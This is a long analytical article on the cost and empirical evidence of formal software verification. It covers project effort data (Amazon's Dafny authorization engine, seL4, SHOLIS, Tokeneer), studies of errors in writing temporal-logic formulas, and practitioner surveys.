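Amazon's authorization engine decides whether to allow each customer request, about a billion times per second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how Amazon replaced the old Java engine with a verified one written in Dafny. The implementation has 2,751 lines, the specification and proofs have 11,570, and models of the Java libraries add 1,557. The paper gives the ratio of specification and proof to implementation as 5 to 1, which is about right if the library models count as specification. Without them, the ratio is closer to 4 to 1.

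The project that Chakarov and colleagues describe took four years. They give no total in person-years, so nobody can calculate the effort per line, but the paper has 38 authors, including Rustan Leino, who created Dafny. A third of the effort went into the specification, implementation and proofs together, a third into a compiler that translates Dafny into Java readable by ordinary developers, and a third into testing and validation.

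The testing was necessary because no document described exactly what the old engine did. In about three person-months, the team compared an early version of the specification with the old engine on generated inputs and found 13 differences. They later ran both engines side by side on real requests and found seven more errors or gaps in the specification. For example, they had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs, but the old engine kept them, which occasionally changed a decision. The proofs could not have revealed any of these seven problems, because the new code correctly implemented a slightly wrong specification.

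### What predicts the cost of a proof

All these totals were known only at the end. A manager needs an estimate at the beginning, and the group behind seL4 has looked for one in its own records. Staples and Jeffery (2014) compared the length of proofs with the time people spent on them in nine projects connected with seL4, and found a strong linear relationship, both for whole projects and for individual people. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, then compared the size of the statement to be proved with the length of its proof. They found a quadratic relationship. Leaving out constant terms, the two results are:

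```
L ≈ a · s²       s = size of the statement,  L = lines of proof
E ≈ b · L        E = effort in person-weeks

E ≈ a · b · s²
```

If a statement of size 10 needs 20 lines of proof, one of size 30 needs about 180. The proof is nine times as long and, by the second relation, takes nine times as much work. A statement about robots' positions, speeds and braking distances is several times as large as n ≤ 1, so its proof is likely to be longer by a much larger factor.

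The second study uses 15,018 lemmas and about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and the two largest software verifications in a public archive of Isabelle proofs. All of the data comes from one proof assistant, and most of it from experts. It includes only finished proofs, not attempts that someone abandoned and deleted. The constants a and b probably vary with the people and the kind of software, so a new team would have to measure them on its own first proofs. Even then, the team could make an estimate only after writing the statement, because it wouldn't know the statement's size before that.

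In an earlier study of only one system, Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) tried to predict the size of the specification. They found that the number of lines in a specification correlated with the number of lines of code. Function points, a common measure of how much a program does for its users, did not predict either number.

CompCert, a C compiler that specialists proved correct in Coq, offers a rough outside check on the linear relation. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) reports about two person-years of work for about 37,000 lines of Coq, of which 14 percent are the compiler itself. The remaining 32,000 lines are specification and proof, or about 16,000 lines per person-year, compared with 10,000 for seL4 if all 20 person-years are counted. The two projects differ sevenfold in effort per line of program but less than twofold in effort per line of proof.

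Lines of code are therefore a poor basis for comparing projects. The blog post on seL4 argues against comparing ratios of proof to code, which is fair only if the two grow in proportion. A large system with many interacting parts can have a worse ratio than a small one even if both teams work equally fast. The ratio varies just as much among small programs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) lists a 19-line Rust program with a 412-line proof and a 67-line program with a 336-line proof.

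### A thousand lines on a budget of six person-months

Suppose a company wants to verify a safety component of 1,000 lines, for example the controller of a warehouse track with many sections, and has six person-months for it. A person-month here means 20 days of 8 hours. The measured rates give very different answers:

| Rate | Basis | Person-months for 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, full proof effort | 20 person-years for 7,500 lines | 32 |
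| seL4, without reusable libraries | 11 person-years for 7,500 lines | 18 |
| SHOLIS, whole project | 19 person-years for 27,000 lines | 8.4 |
| CompCert, whole development | 2 person-years for 5,200 lines | 4.6 |
| Tokeneer, whole project | 38 lines per day | 1.3 |

The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, mainly because the teams had different tasks. The seL4 team proved that low-level C code, full of pointers and shared data, does exactly what its specification requires. The Tokeneer team proved selected security and functional properties and the absence of run-time errors, in a language designed to make such proofs easy. The SHOLIS figure includes management, much testing, and work on large parts of the program for which the team proved only that no run-time error can occur. Proof accounts for only 0.5 of its 8.4 person-months.

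All five rates come from specialists, and nobody has measured how much higher they would be for beginners. The closest evidence is the two- to threefold difference between the two processors at Rockwell Collins. If a factor of three is about right, the Tokeneer rate becomes four person-months, which leaves two for training and for the tests that Tokeneer's figures omit. This would just fit the budget. CompCert's rate wouldn't fit even with a factor of two, and seL4's is three times the budget before allowing for inexperience.

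Six person-months may be enough to prove the absence of run-time errors and a few carefully chosen safety properties, if the team has a mentor and can write the component in a suitable language. That is far too little effort for a complete proof of ordinary C code. Barnes and colleagues warn that the learning curve is steep for many organisations, and recommend good training and continuous coaching.

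### The last hundred obligations

Tools often report how many obligations they proved automatically, and a high percentage looks reassuring. Suppose the component generates 2,000 of them. This is a plausible number, since SHOLIS had about one for every three lines of Ada, while *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) counts 7.3 per line of implementation. If the tool proves 95 percent, 100 remain:

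```
1 hour each:   100 hours  =  12.5 days  =  0.6 person-months
1 day each:    100 days                 =  5 person-months
```

Proving the remaining obligations takes a tenth of the budget in the first case and five sixths in the second, which leaves the team one month for the requirements, the specification, the code and the training. At the rover's level of automation, where people had to prove only 8 of 634 obligations, about 25 would remain, and proving them would take little more than a month even at a day each. At SHOLIS's 76 percent automation, 480 would remain, which would take 3 person-months at an hour each or 24 at a day each.

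Experts seem to need less than an hour on average for each proof obligation that an automatic prover leaves unproved. Proof of the SHOLIS code took 4 percent of 19 person-years, or about 1,460 hours, for 2,200 such obligations. This is 40 minutes each, including the time spent writing 20,000 lines of annotations, although the team justified a few obligations informally instead of proving them. Lecomte's figure of 35 euros per interactive proof in the B method, which railway companies use for driverless metros, is similar. It would pay for roughly half an hour of work if an engineer costs 70 euros an hour.

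But an average doesn't show the risk to the schedule, which comes from the few slowest obligations. If the 100 obligations were distributed like those at Bosch, about 94 would take less than a minute each, three would take up to an hour, and three would take longer, with no upper limit. A team could finish 97 of them in an afternoon and still miss its deadline because of the other three, which a beginner can't identify in advance.

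Like the rover's figures, this calculation starts from finished annotations and leaves out the search for missing invariants.

### The cost of changing proved software

Software usually changes after someone proves it correct. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that this "sounds the death knell for verification", because a small change to a program can invalidate a large part of its proof. There are still only a few measurements of this effect.

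Two measurements of the effort needed to change a verified system come from seL4. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that repairing the proofs took about a person-year after the developers added a feature called reply capabilities. For the proof of confidentiality, Klein and colleagues had to remove choices that the specification had left open and then repair the proof of functional correctness. These two tasks took 18.5 person-months, almost as long as the 20.4 spent on the confidentiality proof itself. The original proof took 20 person-years, so the two changes required about 5 and 8 percent as much work. Those amounts are manageable, but another dozen or so changes of this size would take as much work as the original proof. Both were also large changes made by people who knew the proofs well, so they are weak evidence of how much work a small correction would take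 a newcomer.

seL4's proofs have meanwhile grown to a million lines, as *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* reports. They now cover three processor architectures and several configurations, so one change to the kernel may require repairs in more than one place.

At Amazon, proofs sometimes failed even though nobody had changed the code they covered. Dafny passes its proof obligations to an automatic solver, and a slightly different input or a new version of the tool can make the solver search differently and run out of time. Chakarov and colleagues write that most changes to the code or the environment broke at least one proof, which delayed deployment by up to 14 days.

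The team moved all verification to a uniform cloud system, which cut the time for a complete check from 30 minutes to under 10. They ran each proof several times with different random seeds and flagged those whose resource use varied too much. Then they rewrote the worst ones so that each definition is available to the solver only where a proof needs it. This reduced the number of unstable obligations from 41 to 4, but proofs in the text-processing module grew from 300 lines to 1,100. A proof that survives changes can therefore be several times as long as one that only succeeds today, so a team that measures its effort when its proofs first succeed will underestimate the total.

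*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, reports that Bourke and colleagues recommended tools with a shorter wait between an edit and its result, even if they temporarily give up some logical rigour. An engineer who waits half an hour to learn whether a repair worked can try only about 16 repairs in a working day.

King and colleagues published too early to have maintenance figures for SHOLIS. Proof had taken only a small part of the effort, so they expected the structure of the design to affect the cost of later changes more than the proofs would.

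### Whether proof saves money

Barnes and colleagues claim that their approach costs less per line than traditional object-oriented development. They rely on other publications for the comparison, since nobody built a second Tokeneer by ordinary methods. Klein (2016), in *Proof Engineering*, estimates that proof is cheaper than traditional development for software that needs the highest levels of assurance, but costs two to three times as much as high-quality development of ordinary embedded software. The two claims are compatible because their baselines differ. A company that already has to satisfy a strict certification authority may save money with proof, while one that would otherwise write and test its software carefully will probably pay more.

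Some high estimates of the cost of proof are no better supported. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) cites a calculation by Jones and Bonsignour that one engineer would need about 36 years to prove the algorithms of Windows 7. They assume 32,000 provable algorithms and four proofs per day, but neither number was measured. The SHOLIS engineers proved about twelve obligations per day, although an obligation is usually much smaller than a whole algorithm.

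*I ****ing hate Science*, an essay by someone who teaches formal methods professionally, concedes that there is almost no empirical evidence that formal methods make software cheaper to deliver. *please measure verification burden* says that even at companies that specialise in proof, cost estimates are anecdotes with very wide margins of error. King and colleagues, who have better data than most, call SHOLIS a commercial development and "not a scientific experiment". They had not compared how serious the faults from the different phases were, and they considered 330 faults from one project too few to be conclusive.

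All the proofs on SHOLIS took about 15 person-months and unit testing took 57, so proof would have made up for the effort it took if it had let the team cut unit testing by a little more than a quarter. This seems possible, since a sample of the faults found in unit testing showed that proving the code first should have found them too. The team would still have needed unit tests for two small but critical calculations, where testing found faults and the proof tool could not reason about rounding errors. The SHOLIS team did both proof and unit testing, while on Tokeneer the company largely relied on SPARK's checks in place of extensive module tests.

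## Experiments on how people read, write and prove specifications

Nobody built SHOLIS or Tokeneer a second time without formal methods, so we can't tell from their records how much difference the methods made. An experiment can measure this by giving the same task to two similar groups, only one of which uses formal methods. Such experiments are rare. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) describe the evidence that formal methods are useful and easy to use as scarce and largely anecdotal, and they give only two examples of comparative studies. One is a 2002 experiment with students, which other researchers soon strongly criticized.

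### Student teams that programmed a lift

In *Formal Methods Application* (2002), Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson compared two groups of undergraduates who programmed a lift simulation, mostly in pairs. One group had been through a formal methods curriculum and had to submit a formal specification with the program. The control group had taken the same kind of courses without the formal part. All six programs from the formal group passed all six test cases, but only five of the eleven from the control group did.

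Luck is an unlikely explanation. Eleven of the 17 teams passed. If the training made no difference, the formal teams were simply six of the 17 picked at random, and the probability that all six were among those that passed is

```
C(11,6) / C(17,6)  =  462 / 12,376  ≈  0.037
```

Berry and Tichy (2003), in *Comments on "Formal Methods Application"*, reconstructed the data, used a different test and also found the difference significant, but they reject the conclusion that formal methods caused it.

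Berry and Tichy's main objection is that nobody picked the six at random. The students had volunteered for a harder data structures course and two extra courses, one of which came after the experiment. Both groups had similar scores in the standard test for university applicants, but in an analytic exam in their final year the formal methods students answered 36 percent more questions correctly than the average. Berry and Tichy doubt that a few courses in formal methods could raise general analytic skill that much, and suspect that these students were better from the start. Berry argues on his university web page that the better students chose the voluntary class, and that better students write more correct programs.

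There is also almost no record of how the control teams worked. None of them handed in a design diagram, although the experimenters had invited them to, and some may have started coding at once. If so, the experiment compared formal specification with no planning, whereas a manager would want to know how it compares with a careful specification in English.

The test also used only six cases, which cover very few of the possible situations. A single lift with ten floors and one call button on each already has 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 combinations of position and waiting calls. Berry and Tichy would have generated many random cases and compared each program's output with that of a trusted one. They also regret that nobody recorded the students' working time, because if the formal teams worked twice as long, that alone would explain their better programs.

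Sobel and Clarkson (2003), in *Response to "Comments on 'Formal methods application'"*, replied that many of the supposed faults were misunderstandings and that others are inherent in any educational experiment. The second point is fair, because a university can't force randomly chosen students to take extra courses, as Berry and Tichy acknowledge. But the data still can't separate the effect of the training from differences between the students who chose it and those who didn't. Berry and Tichy suggest avoiding this problem by training everyone and drawing lots just before the task to decide which teams write a formal specification.

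The dispute also affects how much we can conclude from the case reports. Berry suspects that many successes of formal methods are due to the kind of people who choose to use them, since such people would improve almost any project. The first Amazon engineers to learn TLA+ and those who stayed with Z at CMG fit this description.

### A gateway specified twice

In the 1990s, British Aerospace compared formal and conventional specification on a real product, a trusted gateway, which is a security component that controls which messages may pass from one system to another. *Formal and informal specifications of a secure system component* (Fitzgerald, Brookes and colleagues, 1994) reports the first results. British Aerospace produced two design specifications from the same informal requirements, one conventional and one partly written in VDM-SL, a notation that resembles Z. The specifiers raised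 a query whenever something in the requirements was unclear, and the researchers logged each query.

The formal specification led to more queries, and these tended to be about data rather than design. This is to be expected, because anyone defining a message in VDM-SL has to decide whether it may be empty and whether it may carry two security labels, while a conventional specification can leave both questions to the programmer. The result also agrees with SHOLIS, where preparing to prove the specification exposed far more faults than preparing to test it.

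But more queries do not necessarily mean fewer errors. Some queries may have been trivial, and the attention to data may have come at the expense of questions about design. There was also only one specification of each kind, so an unusually inquisitive engineer on the formal side could have produced the same difference. The European Union's research database, CORDIS, describes what appears to be the same project. The company wanted to find out how much effort each approach took and how many of the customer's requirements the first design satisfied, neither of which can be measured by counting queries.

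### Errors in temporal logic

Both comparisons treat formal specification as a single skill and look at what comes out at the end. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, looked at single formulas instead. They tested how well people understand linear temporal logic (LTL), which many model checkers and some robot planners use to state what must be true over time. A formula in LTL describes a sequence of states. The students in the later rounds used a version with English words:

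| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| always(x) | x holds now and in every later state |
| eventually(x) | x holds now or in some later state |
| after(x) | x holds in the next state |
| x until y | y holds at some point, and x holds in every state before that |

The participants translated formulas into English, translated English sentences into formulas, and decided whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

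In 2020, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote questions for each other and answered them, which gave the researchers a stock of difficult questions. They then gave the best ones to 57 students in 2021, to 29 researchers who all knew some LTL and mostly worked in formal methods, and to 11 students in 2022 who explained their reasoning aloud. Before the test, the 2021 students had completed four lectures, a lab session and two assignments, about as much training as an engineer might get from a short course.

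| Share of wrong answers | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a sequence satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translating a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translating English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The first row follows from the errors that Greenman and colleagues counted, and they report the other two rows directly. Every group did worst at writing formulas, which is the task that matters most because a checker or planner applies whatever formula it is given.

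The questions were deliberately chosen because they had caused many errors, so these percentages don't predict error rates in everyday work. Some of the English sentences were also ambiguous. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on at some point, or that it is off now and later comes on. In the 2021 round, 18 of the formulas marked wrong were correct under an unintended reading. Accepting them would lower the error rate from 47 to about 41 percent. The figure for the researchers who took part is less certain because each wrote only two formulas, 58 in all.

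The most common error in writing was to leave out "always". Take the rule that the controller of the one-robot track section must not give permission to enter while the section is occupied:

```
wrong:    occ ⇒ not permit
right:    always(occ ⇒ not permit)
```

The first formula applies only to the first state. The section is empty at the start, so the implication is true, and a model checker would accept a controller that later keeps sending robots in. In 2021 this kind of error occurred in 47 of the 285 formulas. People make the same mistake less often when reading, though some take a formula about the first state to mean "whenever".

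English causes some of the trouble. "Wait here until I call you" does not mean that I will call, but in LTL "x until y" is false if y never happens. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 got this wrong. Suppose an engineer writes that the brake stays on until the section is clear. If this is a property to check, the tool will report a run in which the section never clears, and the engineer will probably notice the mistake. If it is an assumption about the surroundings, the proof will ignore every case in which the section stays blocked, and the engineer will get no warning.

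The word "after" also misled students. Several wrote "Red after (not Red)", as one would in English, although the operator takes only one argument. The tool accepted this because it treated a space between two terms as "and". When Greenman and colleagues reported the problem, the board responsible for the modelling language Alloy agreed that in future only a line break will mean "and", so the tool will reject such formulas. The 2022 course also renamed the operator "next_state". Changes like these take little work and help every later beginner.

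### One sentence and two wrong formulas

One question asked for a translation of a sentence stating that the red light is on in exactly one state, which may be the first or any later one. A typical wrong answer was

```
eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))
```

It seems right. At some point the red light is on, and from the next state onwards it is always off. But consider this sequence, in which the last state repeats forever:

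| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | on | off | on | off | off |

The light is on in two states, so the sentence is false. The formula is true, because "eventually" may pick state 3, where the light is on for the last time. Nothing in the formula refers to the states before that. People who write it seem to expect "eventually" to stop at the *first* state in which the light is on. A correct formula has to say that the light was off until then:

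```
(not Red) until (Red and after(always(not Red)))
```

In the sequence above, state 1 can't end the "until" because the light comes on again later, and state 3 can't because the light was already on in state 1. The formula is therefore false, as it should be.

Twelve students in 2021, three in 2022 and two researchers in formal methods made this error. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. The error could be serious in a controller. If "Red" stands for permission to enter a section that only one robot may ever use, the wrong formula allows any number of permissions as long as they eventually stop.

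Four students came closer:

```
((not Red) until Red) and eventually(Red ⇒ after(always(not Red)))
```

Greenman and colleagues explain that the two halves can refer to different states in which the light is on, with anything in between. They read the second half as requiring that the light stays off after some such state, but it requires much less. An implication is true wherever its condition is false, so a single state with the light off satisfies the second half. If the light is off in state 1 and on forever afterwards, the whole formula is true. Even experts on misconceptions in LTL can apparently misread one line of it, which makes the researchers' error rate of 28 percent easier to believe.

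Their study began with a similar incident. At a talk on robot planning, the speaker made a mistake in his short introduction to LTL, and neither he nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it.

The participants wrote their formulas without a model checker, which might have exposed some of their errors. But Greenman and colleagues point out that the system and the formula can be wrong in the same way. A programmer who wrongly thinks that permission may be given twice will write a controller and a property that both allow it, and the model checker will find no violation.

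### Reading a model checker's output at Bosch

Even when the formula is right and the tool finds a violation, somebody has to understand the result. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, studied this with automotive engineers at Bosch. They focused on a check that determines whether the contracts of a system's components together guarantee the contract of the whole system. For example, if a brake has to react within 200 milliseconds, but its sensor may take 80, its controller 70 and its actuator 60, each figure looks reasonable but the total is 10 milliseconds too high.

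First they surveyed 41 engineers, all with some knowledge of formal methods, although about half had less than two years' experience. Formal notation divided them: 18 found it at least slightly hard to understand and 14 at least slightly easy. They largely agreed about inconsistent specifications, which 30 of the 41 found hard to identify. One engineer explained that anybody can see the conflict between x < 10 and x > 20, but it becomes hard to find when the second condition concerns another variable that depends on x somewhere else:

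```
x < 10            in the first component
y > 20            in the second
y = x + 5         in a third document
```

The last two lines imply that x is greater than 15, which contradicts the first. No single line is wrong, and a real specification may have hundreds of lines.

Even among the eleven engineers who called themselves experts, five found formal notation hard and three found it easy. One participant said that the notation is straightforward but using it to express real requirements is difficult, which agrees with the pattern in the LTL tests. But the survey measured only how hard the engineers thought these tasks were. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists and recommendations, so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

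In the second part, 13 of the engineers first received a model checker's raw output for an airbag system. This output consisted of the violated formula and a list of states with the value of every variable. The engineers had to identify the inconsistent components, explain the cause and suggest a repair. They then watched a video about a new tool that explains such output. The tool names the conflicting components and requirements in language close to English, and highlights the relevant states and variables. Finally, they did the same exercise for an electric power steering system with the tool's explanation.

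Most participants said that the explanation helped them understand the problem better and faster, and Kaleeswaran and colleagues conclude that it enabled the engineers to understand the inconsistencies well. The explanation probably does help, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell how much. Participants did the second exercise after practising on the first, and it concerned a different system, which may have been easier. They had just seen a video presenting the tool, and its inventors were asking for their opinions. Participants also worked from home and reported their own times.

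Kaleeswaran and colleagues state that the test had no control group. They considered it far too ambitious to find the 30 or 40 suitable engineers that a proper experiment would need, even in a company as large as Bosch. Even with only 13 people, half could have started with the steering system and half with the airbag, which would have shown whether one was easier.

### Experiments on proving

There is even less evidence on how beginners cope with proof, because most of the recent studies observe experts. For example, *What's in a Proof?* (2025) recorded in detail how experts worked in F\* and Verus, two languages for writing programs together with their proofs. Even these experts found it hard to work in the study's environment without their usual tools. The same paper describes a study by Shi and colleagues of 30 people who use Rocq or Lean. They build a proof by trying a step, reading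 the response and trying again, and they rely heavily on outside resources. A short test on an unfamiliar computer removes much of this support, so it probably makes both experts and beginners look less capable than they are. Installing the tools on one's own computer seems to be a smaller problem, since most developers questioned for *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025) had no conflicts when doing so.

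The most relevant task for a beginner is finding out why a proof fails. In *A New Interaction Concept for Interactive and Autoactive Program Verification* (2026), six people tried this on two similar versions of a small Java program, with about 40 lines of code and 50 lines of specification. They used a new display that shows the open proof goals inside the source code, while the older display shows them as separate logical formulas. The researchers deliberately designed the test to favour the older display. This is a better choice than Bosch's order because the design can't then explain any advantage of the new display. But the six participants were specialists, most of them long-time users of KeY, the verifier used in the test, whereas a beginner has to learn what a proof goal is before its display can make much difference.

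*Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover* (2025) describes eleven sessions over one semester at the University of Zurich, in which students learned to prove course material in Lean. It compares them with other students using interviews and the final exam. The Lean students were volunteers, so better exam results could be due to the kind of student who signs up for more mathematics. The same weakness was at issue in the dispute about the lift more than twenty years earlier.

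*LeanSide* (2026) tests a system that lets students write proofs in ordinary language and uses Lean to check them. In 27 two-hour sessions, students chose problems from their course and, before submitting each proof, rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that it was correct. None of them could have written even a simple proof in Lean. The ratings are useful because a proof assistant should correct a beginner's confidence in a wrong proof. But the system handles the formal notation, so the sessions can't show how the students would manage it themselves. *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), an experiment with the verifier Dafny, has a similar limit, because results from students using an AI assistant don't show what they could prove alone.

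None of these studies reports how often engineers with a week of training succeed in proving something about their own code.

### From a two-hour test to a real project

Of these experiments, the LTL study gives the strongest evidence about the errors people make in their first hours with a notation. The same errors appeared in several groups, with two kinds of syntax and two subjects, lights and a locomotive. The 2022 students explained their reasoning aloud, so real misunderstandings could also be distinguished from slips. All the students came from the same course with the same teacher, but the researchers who took part did not, and they made many of the same errors.

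How these errors affect a project depends on how many formulas it needs and who checks them. Suppose a team writes ten properties, each with the researchers' 28 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is

```
without any check:                       0.72¹⁰   ≈   4%
if a check finds nine errors in ten:     0.972¹⁰  ≈  75%
```

The 28 percent comes from questions chosen for their difficulty, so the first result is probably too pessimistic for simple properties. But real properties can be much longer than one line, and Greenman and colleagues suspect that complicated formulas cause further errors that their short ones did not reveal. In either case, the quality of the checking affects the result more than a modest improvement in the writer's skill.

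No experiment has measured how well engineers do that checking after some months on a real project. By then they have a model checker, colleagues who read their formulas and perhaps a house style like CMG's, and they know their system far better than a student knows a panel with three lights. But they also face deadlines and changing requirements. An experiment long enough to include all this would require paying two teams to build the same product, and British Aerospace's gateway seems to be the closest anyone has come.

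Greenman and colleagues think some participants would have avoided their mistakes if the question had also asked for one sequence of states that satisfies the formula and one that does not. Without a specialist's help, an engineer can write two such sequences for every property before using it and check them with the tool. For the red light, the sequence that does not satisfy the formula would only need to contain two flashes.

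## What practitioners say in surveys and interviews

Most experiments last a few hours, so they can't show what troubles people after months of work on real proofs. Several research groups have asked people with that experience. The answers are fairly consistent, but most come from people who stayed with formal methods, many of whom build the tools themselves.

### What experienced users find difficult

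For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who use a proof assistant or an automated verifier to prove that code meets its specification. In about an hour, each person was asked to describe a success and a failure, what takes the most time, and what keeps others from adopting the method. The researchers grouped the answers by subject and counted how many people raised each one. They excluded one interview because the person had too little experience with this kind of proof.

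| Subject | People who raised it, of 29 |
|---|---|
| Proof is worthwhile mainly for critical software | 22 |
| Proof takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Automated verifiers are slow | 16 |
| It is hard to explain the work to non-experts | 15 |
| Tools are immature | 13 |
| Doing the proof is one of the hardest parts | 12 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain | 12 |
| Proof needs well-defined requirements | 11 |
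| Proofs break unpredictably | 8 |

These counts come from open-ended interviews, so the 17 people who didn't mention maintenance may not have thought of it at the time. The order of the topics is therefore only a rough guide to their importance.

Eleven people insisted on well-defined requirements because a vague one, such as "robots must not get too close", can't be proved until somebody decides how close is too close. Seven said that some requirements are hard to express formally, and five found it hard to choose how much a specification should demand. For the track section, it is easy but useless to prove that the number of robots is never negative. Proving that every robot gets in within two seconds would be useful, but that depends on how fast the robot in front drives out, which the controller's code doesn't determine.

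One interviewee said the bottleneck was turning the user's intention into a specification, and Brugger and colleagues were surprised that this was harder than the proof in some projects. The engineers at BAE Systems also had no requirements for individual functions, which they needed before they could write any contracts. But twelve interviewees named the proof as one of the hardest parts, so the interviews don't show that specification is usually harder.

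Interviewees gave conflicting advice on when to start verification. Three recommended starting early, because the structure of a program has a large effect on how hard it is to prove. Four said that proof suits code that no longer changes much, a view that Brugger and colleagues call a consensus despite the small number. They also point out the conflict between the two views. A team that starts early has to repair its proofs after every change, while a team that waits may have to rewrite finished code, as five interviewees reported. The best compromise is probably to separate a small critical component from the rest early on and keep its design stable. Brugger and colleagues recommend such a separation, mainly because it reduces the number of unproved assumptions about the surrounding code.

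### Why automation both helps and hinders

Ten interviewees wanted more automation, but nine complained that automated verifiers are black boxes.

An automated verifier passes each proof obligation to a solver, along with the facts that the proof may use. The solver searches for values that make all the facts true and the goal false. If it shows that none exist, the obligation is proved. If it finds some, they may show the engineer what is wrong. The solver can also stop or run out of time before determining whether such values exist.

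Facts that begin with "for all" cause many of these failures, and eight interviewees named them as a difficulty. A solver can't try every possible value, so it usually tries the ones that already appear in its formulas. Suppose a long track has the rule that closing a section also closes the next one:

```
for all s:   closed(s)  ⇒  closed(next(s))
```

If section A is closed, the solver can apply the rule to A and conclude that next(A) is closed. This gives it a new value to apply the rule to, so it can conclude that next(next(A)) is closed, and so on without end. The solver can spend all its time on this even if the goal has nothing to do with closed sections. One interviewee said that an overloaded solver can't even prove that one plus one is two.

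This also explains why a small edit can break a proof elsewhere in the program. The solver often receives many facts that a proof doesn't need. If a programmer adds the rule about closed sections in one file, the solver may also receive it during a proof about robot speeds in another. That proof may then run out of time, even if it took two seconds before the edit and its statement is still true. One interviewee said, "you slightly tweak a definition, then you have random proofs breaking CI" (continuous integration, the automatic checks that run after every change).

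The usual remedy is to give the solver fewer facts, as Amazon's team did by hiding definitions. Programmers also prove an intermediate statement separately and let later proofs use only the result. This works, but someone has to decide which facts each proof needs, which is part of doing the proof by hand. Seven users of automated tools described having to guide the solver in ways like these. Guiding it is especially hard for beginners, who can't see which facts the solver received or what it did with them.

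Even specialists often can't tell why a proof has failed. One said that the cause might be the tool, the solver or an error in the program, and that it is hard to know which. Ten interviewees thought counterexamples would help. Proof assistants give users more control, but those who used them complained about the amount of manual work.

### Researchers speaking about engineers

Of the 30 interviewees, 14 were students, mostly doctoral, and 13 were senior researchers. Only three called themselves software developers or proof engineers, and 17 helped to build tools they used. Brugger and colleagues acknowledge this bias but note that 27 of the interviews covered industrial projects. This helps more with questions about the projects, such as whether the proofs were stable, than with questions about ordinary engineers, because the people who said that proof takes a lot of expertise were mostly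 experts describing other people's difficulties.

The interviewee left out for inexperience was probably the closest of the 30 to a non-specialist engineer, although the exclusion was sensible for a study of experience with proof. The published results contain only second-hand accounts of people who tried the tools and stopped. One interviewee said that engineers try a new way of working, run into a barrier and go back to what they know.

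### Beginners who asked for help

Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira studied users closer to beginners in *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* They collected 1,420 questions about Dafny, Frama-C and similar tools from the programming help site Stack Overflow. People who post there are stuck but haven't given up, so their questions may include difficulties that a survey of successful users would miss.

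The researchers analysed far fewer than 1,420 questions. They used a program that groups texts by the words they share, then read the most typical questions in each group. Of the 209 questions they read first, 79 were unsuitable, so they removed these, ran the program again and read 145 questions in eight groups, three of which had no clear common subject. About 21 of the questions concerned proof. In nine of them, the programmer didn't know how to begin. Five were about loop invariants, three about a proof that had got stuck halfway, and two about a verifier that ran out of time. These questions show that such difficulties exist, but they are too few to show how common each one is.

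Oliveira and colleagues then surveyed 31 users. Twenty had difficulty designing a proof that the verifier would accept, and 15 had difficulty completing one. Most didn't consider loop invariants a problem, probably because many had only worked on small exercises. In larger projects, finding invariants is one of the hardest skills. Of the 18 beginners, defined as users with up to three years' experience, 16 had first met these languages in an optional university course. Twelve of the 13 experienced users had met them at work.

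The two groups gave similar answers to most questions. Of seven difficulties with proof, only one was significantly worse for beginners, namely how to express why a loop or recursion must end. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about 2.7 percent, but there were seven comparisons. If they were independent and the groups were really the same, the probability of at least one result below 5 percent would be

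```
1 − 0.95⁷  ≈  30%
```

So this difference may well be due to chance. Oliveira and colleagues point out that, with only 31 people, the survey could also have missed real differences. But 12 of the 18 beginners wanted a better search function in the documentation, compared with 2 of the 13 experienced users. Most beginners also struggled to understand how a verifier translates their code for the solver, while experienced users felt more confident about this.

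When survey participants described further difficulties in their own words, they most often mentioned slow tools and poor error messages, seven times each. Only one person mentioned unstable proofs, compared with eight of the 29 people whom Brugger and colleagues interviewed. This is unsurprising, because a student who hands in an exercise never has to keep its proof working after the program changes.

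### Sixty-two projects and no failures

*Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) is the largest older collection of industrial projects that used formal methods. It covers 62 projects through questionnaires, 56 of which were answered by people who had taken part in the project. Respondents said formal methods had been successful in 95 percent of the projects and had mixed opinions about the other 5 percent. Nobody ruled out using similar methods again.

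A result without a single failure reflects the sample more than the methods. The researchers called it a "highly biased sample" in an earlier draft, *Verification and Formal Methods*, and Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues warn in a short summary, *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, that it can't support general conclusions.

The cost figures are particularly unreliable. In the earlier draft, which covered 54 projects, respondents reported lower costs for 4 percent of projects and higher costs for 6 percent. In the later version, which covered 62 projects, they reported lower costs for 37 percent and higher costs for 7 percent. The number of projects with savings thus rose from about 2 to about 23. The eight added projects can account for at most eight of the additional savings reports, so the rest must come from new or reclassified answers about the first 54 projects.

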